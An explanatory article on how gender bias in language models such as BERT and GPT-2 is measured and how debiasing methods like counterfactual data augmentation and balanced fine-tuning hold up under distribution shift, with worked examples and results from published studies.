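# Evaluating gender debiasing of language models under distribution shift

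## Measuring gender bias and the ways test data can differ from training data

A language model assigns probabilities to words based on patterns in a very large body of text. In much of that text, nurses are women and engineers are men, and the model's probabilities reflect this. Gender bias here means a model's tendency to favor one gender for a word or person when the surrounding text gives no reason to. Two common ways to reduce this bias ("debiasing") train the model further. Gender-balanced fine-tuning uses text with equal numbers of male and female references. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) adds a copy of each training sentence with the gendered words swapped.

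After debiasing training, a model usually scores better on sentences like the ones it trained on. The improvement may not extend to other occupations, names or tasks, and whether it does depends partly on how one measures bias.

### Reading a preference off the probabilities

Masked models, the best known of which is Google's BERT, learn to predict hidden tokens (whole words or pieces of words) from the text on both sides. For any blank in a sentence, the model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One can therefore give BERT "___ is a nurse" and compare the probabilities of "he" and "she". The sentence doesn't specify the nurse's gender. If "she" gets 0.60 and "he" gets 0.15 (invented figures), the model favors "she" by four to one, probably because of the word "nurse".

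A model that gives "he" a higher probability than "she" in "___ is a programmer" probably associates the occupation with men, but the model may also just favor "he" at the start of a sentence. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (Kurita, Vyas and colleagues, 2019) proposed a correction for this. It divides the probability of "he" in "___ is a programmer" by the probability of "he" when the occupation is also blank, and does the same for "she". The difference between the logarithms of the two ratios measures how much "programmer" shifts the model's preference between the pronouns. A model that favored "he" equally for every occupation would score as unbiased with the correction and biased without it, so the uncorrected figure is the better guide to what a model will write.

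After the correction, BERT still associated 88.5% of a sample of well-paid job titles more closely with "he" than with "she", along with 80.0% of positive character traits and 78.9% of negative ones. The cause is unclear, but because most words in all three groups lean male, some general lean toward "he" probably survived the correction.

Autoregressive models, such as GPT-2 and Llama, predict the next token. *Taking a Step Back* (van der Wal, 2026) explains that GPT-2 attends only to earlier tokens, while BERT uses the tokens on both sides. Filling the blank in "___ is a nurse" therefore doesn't work as a test for GPT-2, because it would have to predict the pronoun before seeing the occupation. One solution is to compare the probabilities of whole sentences, such as "He is a nurse" and "She is a nurse", by multiplying the token probabilities in each. Another is to put the occupation first,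 as the OccuGender benchmark does in *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (Chen, Chithrra Raghuram et al., 2025). A typical prompt is "I have a friend who is a firefighter", and the benchmark measures the probability that the next word is "He", "She" or "They". If an answer has several tokens, the benchmark multiplies their probabilities. It then adds up the probabilities of all answers that indicate the same gender and expresses each gender's total as a share of the combined total.

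Chen and colleagues ran this test on ten open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. On these indirect prompts, the male share for 20 male-dominated jobs ranged from 73% to 94%, and the female share for 20 female-dominated jobs ranged from 55.3% to 87.2%. The real workforces in those jobs were on average 94.4% male and 89.2% female, respectively. The models' preference counts as bias under the definition used here, even if it only reflects employment, because the sentence contains no evidence about this particular firefighter. Chen and colleagues leave open what the ideal behavior would be.

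Words that split into several tokens are hard to score with masked models. Researchers often multiply the probabilities of the tokens, as *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) does, but this tends to penalize longer words. Some researchers drop such words instead. The problem is worse when a test uses first names instead of pronouns, because many names are missing from a model's vocabulary.

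### From one sentence to a score

The pronoun log ratio is log2 of P(he) divided by P(she) in a given sentence. Zero means that the pronouns are equally probable, +1 that "he" is twice as probable as "she", and −1 that "she" is twice as probable as "he". For the invented nurse, it is log2(0.15/0.60), or −2. The ratio doesn't show how large the two probabilities are, so 0.015 and 0.060 would also give −2, although neither pronoun would then be likely. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) therefore also reports P(he) + P(she), to check that the blank is a natural place for a pronoun.

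A single sentence makes a fragile test, since small changes of wording can move the result. Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, averaged the log ratio over 51 sentence patterns for each of 60 occupations. They then took the absolute value for each occupation and averaged again:

mean absolute log ratio = (1/M) Σ_j | (1/N) Σ_i log2( P(he)_ij / P(she)_ij ) |

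Here i runs over the N sentence patterns and j over the M occupations. Without the absolute value, an engineer at +2 and a nurse at −2 would average to zero, and a model with two strong stereotypes would look neutral. With it, the average is 2. The original BERT-base scored 1.27, so a typical occupation favored one pronoun by a factor of about 2.4. However, the absolute value removes information about which pronoun the model favors. A smaller problem is that opposite leanings in two sentences about the same occupation still cancel, because the absolute value comes after the averaging over sentences.

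The stereotype score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model finds the stereotypical version more probable, with 50% indicating no overall preference. Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) note in *StereoSet* that a model can also reach 50% by preferring equal numbers of stereotypes and anti-stereotypes, so opposite biases cancel in this score, unlike in the mean absolute log ratio. The score also ignores the size of each preference. A debiasing method that halved every preference would halve the mean absolute log ratio but leave the stereotype score unchanged. A model that could no longer process English and chose at random would also score 50%. To detect such cases, *StereoSet* adds a language modeling score, which is the percentage of items in which the model prefers a meaningful completion to a nonsensical one.

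### Five benchmarks

Two widely used benchmarks test coreference resolution, the task of deciding which person a pronoun refers to. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution: Evaluation and Debiasing Methods* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two people named by occupation, such as a physician and a secretary. The measure of bias is the difference in accuracy between sentences where the right answer fits the gender stereotype and those where it goes against it.

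*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) introduces Winogender, a set of 720 sentences that pair one of 60 occupations with another participant, such as a paramedic with a passenger, and vary the pronoun between "she", "he" and "they". The researchers warn that Winogender can demonstrate bias in a system but cannot prove that a system has none.

*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) contains 1,508 pairs of sentences written by crowdworkers, covering nine kinds of bias. In one pair, nobody would expect a discovery from a "female" astrophysicist in one sentence and a "male" astrophysicist in the other. StereoSet offers a choice of words to complete a sentence. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the stereotypical option is "soft" and the anti-stereotypical option is "determined". Both benchmarks produce a stereotype score.

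*BBQ* (2021), by Parrish and colleagues, is a set of multiple-choice questions about short scenes, such as one in which a man and a woman are late for a board meeting. When the scene gives too little information to answer the question, the right answer is "Unknown", and the bias score measures whether the wrong answers tend to match the stereotype.

Only 262 of the CrowS-Pairs items concern gender, so small differences in gender scores can be due to chance. On these items, Nangia and colleagues measured stereotype scores of 58.0% for BERT and 64.9% for ALBERT, a related model. Random choice on 262 pairs would score between about 44% and 56% in 95% of cases, so a debiased model that moves from 58% to 55% may have changed very little. In scenes without enough information to answer the question, BBQ scales its bias score by the error rate, as the formulas in *MASCRDM* (2026) show. A model that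 learns to answer "Unknown" more often will therefore improve its score even if its remaining guesses are as stereotyped as before.

Most of these tests are in English and treat gender as binary. Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, found both limits across the 304 papers they reviewed. Winogender's "they" sentences are an exception to the binary treatment, and OccuGender counts answers outside the male and female groups, although it puts non-binary people in the same category as people whose gender is unknown. The stereotypes tested are also largely American. WinoBias takes its occupations from US labor statistics, and CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet relied on crowdworkers in the United States.

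### The gender direction

Several debiasing methods change a model's internal vectors instead of its training text. The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and some directions in the space of these vectors correspond to differences in meaning. Subtracting the average vector for "woman", "she" and "girl" from the average for "man", "he" and "boy" gives the gender direction, along which male and female words differ. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), by Bolukbasi and colleagues, applied this idea to an older kind of word vector that stays the same in every sentence. The method was meant to place neutral words such as "nurse" equally far from "he" and "she" while keeping "father" close to "man".

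Removing the direction takes one line of algebra. Let v be the gender direction, scaled to length 1, and h the vector to clean. The product h·v measures how far h extends along v, and the cleaned vector is

h' = h − (h·v)v

For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then h·v = 2. Subtracting 2v = (1.2, 1.6) from h leaves only the part of h perpendicular to v, which is h' = (0.8, −0.6), so h'·v = 0.

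The operation is exact, but it only removes what lies along that one line. Gonen and Goldberg reported in 2019, in work that Hossain and colleagues summarize, that stereotyped words still clustered together after treatments of this kind. A later technique, iterative nullspace projection, goes further by finding and removing several such directions in turn. Whatever the number, the directions come from a limited set of example words, and nothing in the algebra guarantees that they also capture the gender associations of a first name or an occupation outside that set. (Gender information that stays in the vectors need not show up in the output either.)

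### Five kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a systematic difference between training data and the data a system meets in testing or use, and it can change whether the system appears biased. Zhao and colleagues trained a neural coreference system on OntoNotes, a standard collection of annotated text, then swapped the genders in OntoNotes documents kept for development. The system's F1, an accuracy measure out of 100, fell only from 66.4 to 65.9. On the harder type of WinoBias sentence, the same kind of system scored 73.5 when the answer fitted the gender stereotype and 51.2 when it did not. Zhao and colleagues call WinoBias an "out-of-domain test" for such systems. They argue that ordinary documents contain enough other clues for a system to ignore gender, and that WinoBias removes most of those clues.

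The debiasing experiments test five kinds of shift. One is a change of gendered words or names. For example, the training swaps "he" and "she", and the test uses "father" and "mother", or Michael and Jennifer. Scores can differ a great deal between gendered words even before debiasing. In DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, Hossain and colleagues measured a mean absolute log ratio of 0.63 for "he" and "she" and 2.09 for "his" and "her" over the same 60 occupations. These values correspond to favoring one gender by factors of 1.5 and 4.3. The sentence patterns used for the two pairs were not identical, so wording may account for part of the difference.

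A test can also include new occupations, but switching to a different benchmark doesn't ensure that all of them are new. At least fifteen of the 40 occupations in WinoBias, including nurse, librarian and secretary, are also in Winogender, so a method tuned on one benchmark's occupations would be tested on some of the same occupations in the other. Held-out occupations, meaning those deliberately kept out of training for use in testing, therefore have to be checked word by word.

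Test data can also use sentence forms that are absent from the training data. Nearly all of the 51 "he" and "she" patterns that Hossain and colleagues wrote describe ambition or confidence, such as someone dreaming of being a good engineer or being determined to be a successful one. A model could become neutral in sentences like these and still use "she" for a nurse in a sentence about walking into a room.

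When the task changes, the model resolves pronouns or answers questions instead of filling in a blank. There is reason to expect only a loose connection between bias on the two kinds of task. Kurita and colleagues trained a pronoun resolver on top of BERT and compared its failures with their fill-in-the-blank bias scores. The more a text's topics leaned male, the more often the resolver failed to link a female pronoun to anyone, but the correlation was only 0.207.

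The remaining kind of shift is further training after debiasing. The test may stay the same, but the model changes when someone trains it on new data, such as job applications, which carry their own gender associations.

A summary figure can easily hide a shift. Suppose the debiasing text mentions engineers and nurses but never plumbers or librarians, and the pronoun log ratios are as follows.

| Occupation (invented data) | In the training text | Before | After |
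|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | yes | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| Nurse | yes | −2.4 | −0.2 |
| Plumber | no | +1.8 | +1.3 |
| Librarian | no | −1.6 | −1.1 |

The mean absolute value falls from 2.2 to 0.15 (93%) for the two seen occupations and from 1.7 to 1.2 (29%) for the two unseen ones. Across all four, it falls from 1.95 to 0.675, which a paper could correctly report as a 65% reduction in gender bias. But that figure describes neither group, and the model still favors "he" over "she" for the plumber by a factor of about 2.5. The pooled figure also depends on the proportion of seen to unseen occupations in the test. With nine seen occupations for every unseen one, and the same averages within each group, the reduction would be 88% for the same model.

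## Swapping gendered words in the training text

*Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) for two tasks, coreference resolution and next-word prediction. Zhao and colleagues, who built WinoBias, independently developed nearly the same method that year. Both groups trained small neural networks on one task at a time, so the text they altered was most of what their models learned from. Applying CDA to a pretrained model today alters a much smaller share of the text it learned from.

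### The algorithm

CDA needs a training set and a list of word pairs.

1. Write the list. Lu and colleagues picked theirs by hand, from he–she and king–queen to milkman–milkmaid.
2. Copy every training example, and in the copy replace each listed word with its partner. "The doctor ran because he is late" becomes "The doctor ran because she is late".
3. Use part-of-speech tags to settle ambiguous pronouns. "Her" becomes "him" in "I saw her" and "his" in "her car".
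4. Leave a gendered word alone if it refers to the same person as a proper noun. Otherwise "Queen Elizabeth" would turn into "King Elizabeth".
5. Give the copy the same correct answer as the original. In coreference resolution, the pronoun still refers to the doctor. Next-word prediction needs no such labels.
6. Train on the originals and the copies together.

The new training set is D ∪ {(c(x), y) : (x, y) ∈ D}, where D is the original training set, x is a text, y is its correct answer and c is the swap. Lu and colleagues call the swap "grammatical" if it includes steps 3 and 4 and "naive" if it leaves them out.

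Zhao and colleagues instead replaced every name with a placeholder, so that "John went to his house" became "E1 went to her house" in the copy. This keeps the grammar intact without exempting named people from the swap, but the model is never trained on the names that appear in real text.

### Equal counts

The argument for CDA is that it makes each neutral word occur equally often with male and female words. Suppose "engineer" occurs with "he" in 900 training sentences and with "she" in 100 (invented figures), a log ratio of log2(900/100), or about +3.2. The swapped copies add 100 sentences with "he" and 900 with "she", so the doubled text has 1,000 of each and a log ratio of zero. The same holds for any other neutral word, because every sentence now has a swapped version that occurs equally often. A model that reproduced these frequencies exactly would be equally likely to use either pronoun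 with a neutral word.

Real text can be very unbalanced by gender before any words are swapped. *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports pronoun counts for the text used to train ELMo, an early model that computes a word's vector from the sentence around it. The last column below shows what a complete swap would produce.

| | Male pronouns | Female pronouns | Log ratio | Each gender after doubling |
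|---|---|---|---|---|
| With stereotypically male occupations | 170,000 | 33,000 | +2.4 | 203,000 |
| With stereotypically female occupations | 81,000 | 36,000 | +1.2 | 117,000 |
| In the whole text | 5,300,000 | 1,600,000 | +1.7 | 6,900,000 |

Even the stereotypically female occupations occurred more than twice as often with male pronouns.

The original sentences have to stay in the training set, because training on the swapped copies alone would move "engineer" from +3.2 to −3.2. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained public models further on swapped sentences only. The measured associations shifted more than with both versions, but some occupations ended up leaning toward the opposite gender from the one in the original data.

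The exception for named people also upsets the balance. Suppose 300 of the 900 "he" sentences and 20 of the 100 "she" sentences are about named people. CDA copies those 320 sentences unchanged, so the doubled text has 1,280 "he" and 720 "she" sentences, a log ratio of +0.8. The occupation's overall ratio still improves, but among the named people it stays at 15 to 1. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) raise this objection in *It's All in the Name* with a passage about a man called Tom, a "successful and powerful executive". They argue that repeating the passage unchanged could strengthen the link between "he" and "executive".

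### Bias and accuracy in three models

To measure bias, Lu and colleagues wrote template sentences, inserted one of about 60 occupations, and compared the model's score for the male version with its score for the female version:

aggregate occupation bias = (1/M) Σ_j | (1/N) Σ_i ( s(male)_ij − s(female)_ij ) |

Here i runs over the N templates and j over the M occupations, as in the mean absolute log ratio. In coreference resolution, s is the network's internal score for linking the pronoun to the occupation, in sentences such as "The plumber cried because he was sad". In next-word prediction, s is the natural logarithm of the probability that the occupation follows "He is a" or "The man is a". The pronoun log ratio starts from the occupation, but Lu and colleagues started from the gendered word so that the greater frequency of male pronouns wouldn't count as occupational bias. By that standard,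 the stereotypically female occupations in the table above lean female, since their +1.2 is below the overall +1.7.

They compared CDA with Bolukbasi and colleagues' method of removing the gender direction from the word vectors. Lee and colleagues' coreference system keeps its word vectors fixed during training, so they could remove the direction only beforehand. Clark and Manning's system adjusts its vectors during training, so they could remove it before, after or both. The table gives F1 on the original, unswapped test text for the coreference systems, and perplexity for the language model, which is lower when the model predicts the text better.

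| Treatment | Lee: F1 | Lee: bias | Clark–Manning: F1 | Clark–Manning: bias | Language model: perplexity | Language model: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.20 | 3.00 | 69.10 | 2.95 | 83.39 | 0.054 |
| Direction removed before training | 67.10 | 2.03 | 68.82 | 2.50 | – | – |
| Direction removed after training | – | – | 66.04 | 0.90 | 1128.15 | 0.015 |
| Direction removed before and after | – | – | 66.54 | 1.38 | – | – |
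| Grammatical CDA | 67.40 | 1.03 | 69.02 | 0.93 | 84.03 | 0.029 |
| Naive CDA | – | – | – | – | 83.63 | 0.008 |
| Grammatical CDA, direction removed before | 67.10 | 0.51 | 68.50 | 0.72 | – | – |
| Grammatical CDA, direction removed after | – | – | 66.12 | 2.03 | – | – |
| Grammatical CDA, direction removed before and after | – | – | 65.88 | 2.89 | – | – |

Grammatical CDA cut the bias of both coreference systems by about two thirds and left accuracy almost unchanged. Removing the gender direction after training reduced bias about as much in the Clark–Manning system but lowered its F1 by three points. It also ruined the language model, whose later layers relied on the vectors they were trained with. Removing the direction before training did no harm but was much less effective. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Clark–Manning system relearned the bias from its training text, because removing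 the direction again after training still had an effect.

The last two rows show a risk of combining methods. The average signed bias in these configurations was −2.03 and −2.89, the same size as the unsigned figures, so essentially every occupation now leaned female, including those that men dominate.

Naive CDA reduced the language model's bias by 85%, but that bias was small to begin with. The initial bias of 0.054, in natural logarithms, means that a typical occupation was about 5.5% more probable after one gender than after the other. Naive CDA lowered this difference to 0.8%.

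### A test built from the swap list

Naive CDA scored lower on bias than the grammatical version (0.008 against 0.029), and Lu and colleagues had explained beforehand why its score should be very low. Their bias measure compares a sentence with its naively swapped copy, and naive CDA trains the model on exactly such pairs. The only gendered words in the language-model test are "he", "she", "man" and "woman", and all four are on the swap list.

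A score near zero therefore shows that the network fitted its balanced training data, but it is weak evidence about any other gendered word. Lu and colleagues wrote the template sentences themselves instead of taking them from the training text, so the test wasn't entirely circular, but the templates are very uniform. All 20 of the coreference templates use "he", and nearly all have the form "The [occupation] did something because he was", followed by a word such as "hungry", "late" or "tired".

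WinoBias is a harder test of Zhao and colleagues' version. On its more difficult type of sentence, adding swapped text changed their neural system's scores from 73.5 on stereotypical sentences and 51.2 on anti-stereotypical ones to 65.1 and 59.2. Also using debiased word vectors brought them to 63.9 and 62.8. The gap nearly closed, but almost half of the narrowing came from lower scores on the stereotypical sentences, where the system could no longer use gender to get the right answer. The pronouns in WinoBias were still among the words swapped in the training text, though.

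Webster and colleagues tested the effect of the list directly. Their measure, DisCo, gives a masked model sentences such as "Maria studied ___ at college". It counts how many of the model's preferred completions differ significantly between male and female subjects, averaged over the sentence patterns. One version uses nouns like "the poetess" from the list used for the training swaps. The other uses first names, which weren't swapped in training. When they trained a large BERT from scratch on doubled Wikipedia text, the score for the listed nouns fell by 90%, from 1.0 to 0.1, but the score for names fell only from 3.4 to 3.1. In ALBERT, the score for names rose from 3.1 to 3.7.

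### What balanced text leaves alone

The counting argument applies only to words that appear alongside a listed gendered word in the augmented text. In the language-model data of Lu and colleagues, only about 7,579 of 36,718 sentences contained a listed word, so the copies of the other four fifths are identical to the originals. If plumbers never appear near a listed word, there are no sentences about them to balance. This does little harm in a model trained from scratch, which has no direct evidence about plumbers and gender. A pretrained model may already associate plumbers with one gender, and the new text provides no direct evidence against that association.

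Gendered cues missing from the list keep their full associations. If "Laura" occurs near "nurse" 500 times and "Anthony" 50 times (again, invented numbers), both counts double and the ratio remains 10 to 1. The grammatical swap also keeps "Laura" together with "she", so a model can still link the name to the gender and the gender to the stereotype. The naive swap weakens the link between name and pronoun but produces sentences such as "Laura lost his keys".

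Including a word in the swap list can be as bad as leaving it out. Lu and colleagues paired "manager" with "manageress", which Hall Maudslay and colleagues criticize because "manager" has become a neutral word. Suppose the text has 900 sentences with "he" and "manager" and 100 with "she" and "manager". The swapped copies then have 900 sentences with "she" and "manageress" and 100 with "he" and "manageress". None of the copies contains "manager", so its ratio of "he" to "she" is still 9 to 1 after augmentation. "Manager" is also one of the 40 occupations in WinoBias.

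The third gap is what the model learned before fine-tuning. In *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*, Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024) applied CDA while fine-tuning DistilGPT2, a small pretrained model. They justify it on the grounds that, after augmentation, "she" appears with "doctor" exactly as often as "he" does. This is true of the fine-tuning text. But suppose the pretraining text paired "engineer" with "he" 90,000 times and with "she" 10,000 times. Adding 1,000 of each would lower the pooled log ratio only from 3.17 to 3.05. Fine-tuning doesn't pool counts like this, and recent training usually affects a model far more than its share of the text would suggest. Still, fine-tuning has to shift an existing preference, and the counts can't be used to predict how far it will shift.

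A system can score well on the task even when gender associations remain in its input vectors. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues added ELMo's vectors to a coreference system, which then scored 79.1 on stereotypical and 49.5 on anti-stereotypical WinoBias sentences of the harder type. When they swapped gendered words in the coreference training data, without retraining ELMo, the scores became 65.9 and 64.9. The coreference system had learned to ignore the gender associations in its input, and a new system built on the same vectors would have to learn this again.

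### Substitution and name swapping

Hall Maudslay and colleagues objected to doubling the corpus. In a doubled corpus, nearly every word occurs an even number of times and the vocabulary is too small for the amount of text, and nobody knows exactly how this affects a model. Their alternative, counterfactual data substitution, gives each document a 50% chance of having its gendered words swapped and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The corpus stays the same size, so training takes about half as long as on a doubled corpus. The 1,000 engineer sentences remain 1,000, with an expected 500 for each pronoun. This balance holds only on average, so a single long document about one engineer can tilt it.

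"It's All in the Name" (Hall Maudslay et al., 2019) also swaps first names. It adds name pairs to the 124 word pairs of Lu and colleagues, using the 2,500 most frequent male and 2,500 most frequent female names in US Social Security records. An algorithm matches names that are similar both in frequency and in how strongly they indicate a gender. If names were paired by frequency alone, "John" could be matched with "Taylor", a name many men also have, and changing a male Taylor to John would not change the gender. If names were paired only by how strongly they indicate a gender, "James" could be matched with the rare "Sybil", which would then appear almost entirely where James used to be and become a new marker of male contexts.

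The tests used word2vec, which gives each word a single fixed vector. One test measured whether career words lie closer to male first names and family words to female ones, with an effect size of zero meaning no difference. On a large collection of news text, the original vectors scored 1.74, naive CDA 1.79 and substitution with name swapping 1.45. Naive CDA, whose list of swapped words had no names, did not lower the score, while substitution with name swapping lowered it modestly.

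A test on art and mathematics, which used words like "he" and "sister", gave effect sizes of 1.32 for the original vectors, 0.67 for naive CDA, 1.16 for grammatical CDA and −0.19 for substitution with names. The exception for named people again removed most of the benefit. On Wikipedia text, naive CDA only reduced the effect size on the same test from 1.64 to 1.58, even though nearly all the test's gendered words are common ones that the swap covers. This may be partly because the effect size divides the difference by the spread among words, so a difference that shrinks but stays consistent can still produce a high score.

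Hall Maudslay and colleagues also checked whether the 1,000 most gender-biased words in the original vectors still formed a male and a female cluster after treatment. Name swapping reduced the match between the clusters and gender by 49%, averaged over the two text collections. But a classifier trained on some of the biased Wikipedia words could still assign 88.9% of the others to their original gender.

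### Languages with grammatical gender

Replacing single words fails in Spanish, where articles and adjectives have to agree with the noun. "El ingeniero experto" (the skilled engineer) has to become "la ingeniera experta", with three changes instead of one. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, use software to analyze the grammar of a sentence and then change the gender of one noun. A statistical model of agreement identifies which other words must change with it, and the new forms are then generated. About 90% of the word forms were correct in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew. The method has trouble with phrases like "an engineer and a writer" because it has no way to determine whether the two nouns describe one person.

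The researchers trained language models on Wikipedia text in four languages and compared the log probabilities of phrases such as "el ingeniero bueno" and "la ingeniera buena". Their method reduced the difference by an average factor of 2.5, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. For these two Spanish phrases, the listed log probabilities differ by 3.7 with the original text, 3.8 after naive swapping and 2.0 with their method. (The researchers report 6.2 for naive swapping, which doesn't match the log probabilities they list.) Naive swapping also made the ungrammatical "el ingeniera bueno" more probable than the correct masculine phrase. The nouns in this test came from the same list that determined which sentences to alter, so training and test overlap as much as in the English experiments.

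### Learned rewriters

Swapping gendered words also produces errors in English. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a literature review, gives the example of "she gave birth" becoming "he gave birth". In *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, Tokpo and Calders (2023) found that a dictionary pairing "bachelor" with "spinster" changed a woman's "Bachelor of Science" to a man's "Spinster of Science". The dictionary also lacked "himself" and "herself", so "herself" stayed unchanged in text about women teaching themselves programming, even after the other words were changed to describe men.

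Tokpo and Calders therefore trained a neural network to rewrite whole sentences. Since no collection of correct sentence pairs existed, they made one from the dictionary's output. The first model flagged words that looked improbable in context, a second replaced them, and a third discarded sentences whose gender hadn't changed. The rewriter learned from the remaining pairs, and a separate classifier penalized it during training when the gender of its output stayed the same. The trained rewriter could handle "himself" and some names that the dictionary had missed.

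The rewriter's gain over a good dictionary was small. On Bias in Bios, a set of online biographies used to test how well a classifier predicts occupation, the difference between men and women in correct positive predictions was 0.105 with the original text, 0.045 with dictionary and name swapping, and 0.043 with the rewriter. On a set of toxic comments, the dictionary did better, with a difference of 0.021 against the rewriter's 0.039. Tokpo and Calders had increased the bias in both datasets to make differences easier to see. The rewriter also sometimes changed more than gender, turning a Bachelor of Nursing into a Master of Nursing and "I couldn't read an article" into "I didn't even read an article".

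In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) trained their rewriter on better material, 98,583 rewrites by human annotators. It can also change a person's age or ethnicity, or make their gender non-binary or unspecified, and it replaces the original text instead of adding a rewritten copy. However, a list of words still determines which parts of the training text it rewrites. *FairFlow* (2024) builds the list automatically, using a classifier to pick out words that strongly indicate a gender and a second network to generate a counterpart for each.

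*LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) uses a large language model to write the alternative sentences. The resulting classifier did better than one trained with swapped pronouns, but swapping had already reduced the accuracy gap between male and female examples to 0.7 percentage points, which left little room for improvement. A later section covers *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026), which belongs to the same line of work, along with the theory of why counterfactual training can fail on new data.

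## Fine-tuning BERT and GPT-2 on gender-balanced text

A pretrained model already has gender associations when debiasing begins, and it isn't possible to predict from the word counts in the new text how much of them will remain. Several groups have measured this by training BERT or GPT-2 further on gender-balanced text, and two of the experiments gave very different results. Hossain and colleagues (2025) removed almost all of BERT's preference between "he" and "she" for 60 occupations, whereas Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, changed GPT-2's scores on three bias tests by less than 5%.

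Hossain and colleagues tested the same occupations that they had trained on, while Chintam and colleagues used tests from outside their training corpus. The experiments also differ in other ways that could explain the gap between their results, so they don't establish that debiasing only works for the occupations in the training text.

### An early experiment in English and German

Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020), in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, fine-tuned BERT-base for three passes over GAP, an existing corpus of 4,454 Wikipedia passages built to test coreference resolution. They first swapped the gendered words and first names, using the substitution method of Hall Maudslay and colleagues. The passages weren't selected for the occupations they mention, so any improvement on occupations had to come from fairly general text.

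The test used 60 occupations from US labor statistics: 20 with a very high share of women, 20 with a very low share, and 20 with roughly equal numbers of women and men. Bartl and colleagues put each occupation into five sentence patterns with 18 person words, such as "he" and "my mother". Their score, which uses the correction of Kurita and colleagues, is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the occupation changes the person word's probability. A positive score means the occupation makes the person word more probable.

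| Occupations | Person words | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly men | female | −0.83 | 0.13 |
| Mostly men | male | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Roughly equal | female | −0.35 | 0.20 |
| Roughly equal | male | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Mostly women | female | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Mostly women | male | −0.68 | −0.14 |

For the male-dominated occupations, the gap between male and female words fell from 0.99 to 0.08. For the female-dominated ones it fell from 1.18 to 0.50, so a typical preference of about 3.3 to 1 became 1.6 to 1. It's unclear how much of this came from the swapping, because GAP already had equal numbers of male and female pronouns and Bartl and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the unswapped passages. In two of the three groups, nearly all of the change was in the female words. Bartl and colleagues suggest that a slight surplus of female words and names in the swapped text may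 have contributed.

BERT also leaned male before fine-tuning in occupations where women held about half of the jobs. Newer models can lean female. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia (2026) had OLMo 3, a fully open model family, write about invented people whose gender the prompt didn't specify. The models made a larger share of these people women than in the US workforce, except in heavily male-dominated occupations.

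The same measure failed on a German version of BERT, because German names for occupations usually have a masculine and a feminine form. A female firefighter is a "Feuerwehrfrau", so in a sentence about "meine Mutter" (my mother), the occupation still reveals her gender when "Mutter" is hidden. Female words scored between 2.05 and 2.14 in all three groups of occupations, and male words between 1.34 and 1.46. If the measure captured stereotypes, the scores should have differed more between male-dominated and female-dominated jobs. They mostly reflect grammatical agreement, which isn't bias under the definition used here, since the text gives a reason to prefer one gender. Bartl and colleagues therefore reported no debiasing results for German.

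### Training on the occupations in the test

Hossain and colleagues chose their training text much more narrowly. They took two collections of English news and kept only the sentences that contained both a gendered word from the test and one of the 60 test occupations. They added a gender-swapped copy of each sentence and trained BERT on the result for 200 passes. They did this separately for "he" and "she", for "his" and "her", and for 29 pairs of first names, so each row below describes a model trained and tested on the same gendered words. The scores are mean absolute log ratios, and those after training are averages over five runs.

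| Model | Gendered words | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | he, she | 1.27 | 0.08 | 94% |
| BERT-base | his, her | 2.51 | 0.36 | 86% |
| BERT-base | first names | 1.37 | 0.44 | 68% |
| BERT-large | he, she | 1.98 | 0.15 | 92% |
| BERT-large | his, her | 2.55 | 0.47 | 81% |
| BERT-large | first names | 1.82 | 0.11 | 94% |

For a typical occupation, BERT-base favored either "his" or "her" over the other by a factor of 5.7 before fine-tuning and 1.3 after.

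Producing them took very little text. Hossain and colleagues give the size of the "he" and "she" set as "6848 (3242 × 2)", but 3,242 × 2 is 6,484, so one number is a misprint. Either way, the set had only about 110 sentences per occupation, half of them swapped copies. Training hid a random 15% of the tokens in each pass, so the model had to predict each pronoun about 30 times over 200 passes.

The training set for names had even less variety. Few news sentences contained both an occupation and one of the 58 names, so Hossain and colleagues repeated each sentence with every pair of names. This produced 18,676 sentences, of which they used 6,288. Since 18,676 is 58 × 322, all 18,676 probably came from just 322 news sentences.

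In the experiment, a few thousand sentences overrode a preference that BERT had acquired from billions of words. The effect also transferred to some extent to new sentence forms, since the training sentences came from news reports, while nearly all the test sentences are about ambition or confidence. In a second test, Hossain and colleagues gave the model a gendered word and hid the occupation instead. The differences between male and female versions also shrank, although the occupations were again the same.

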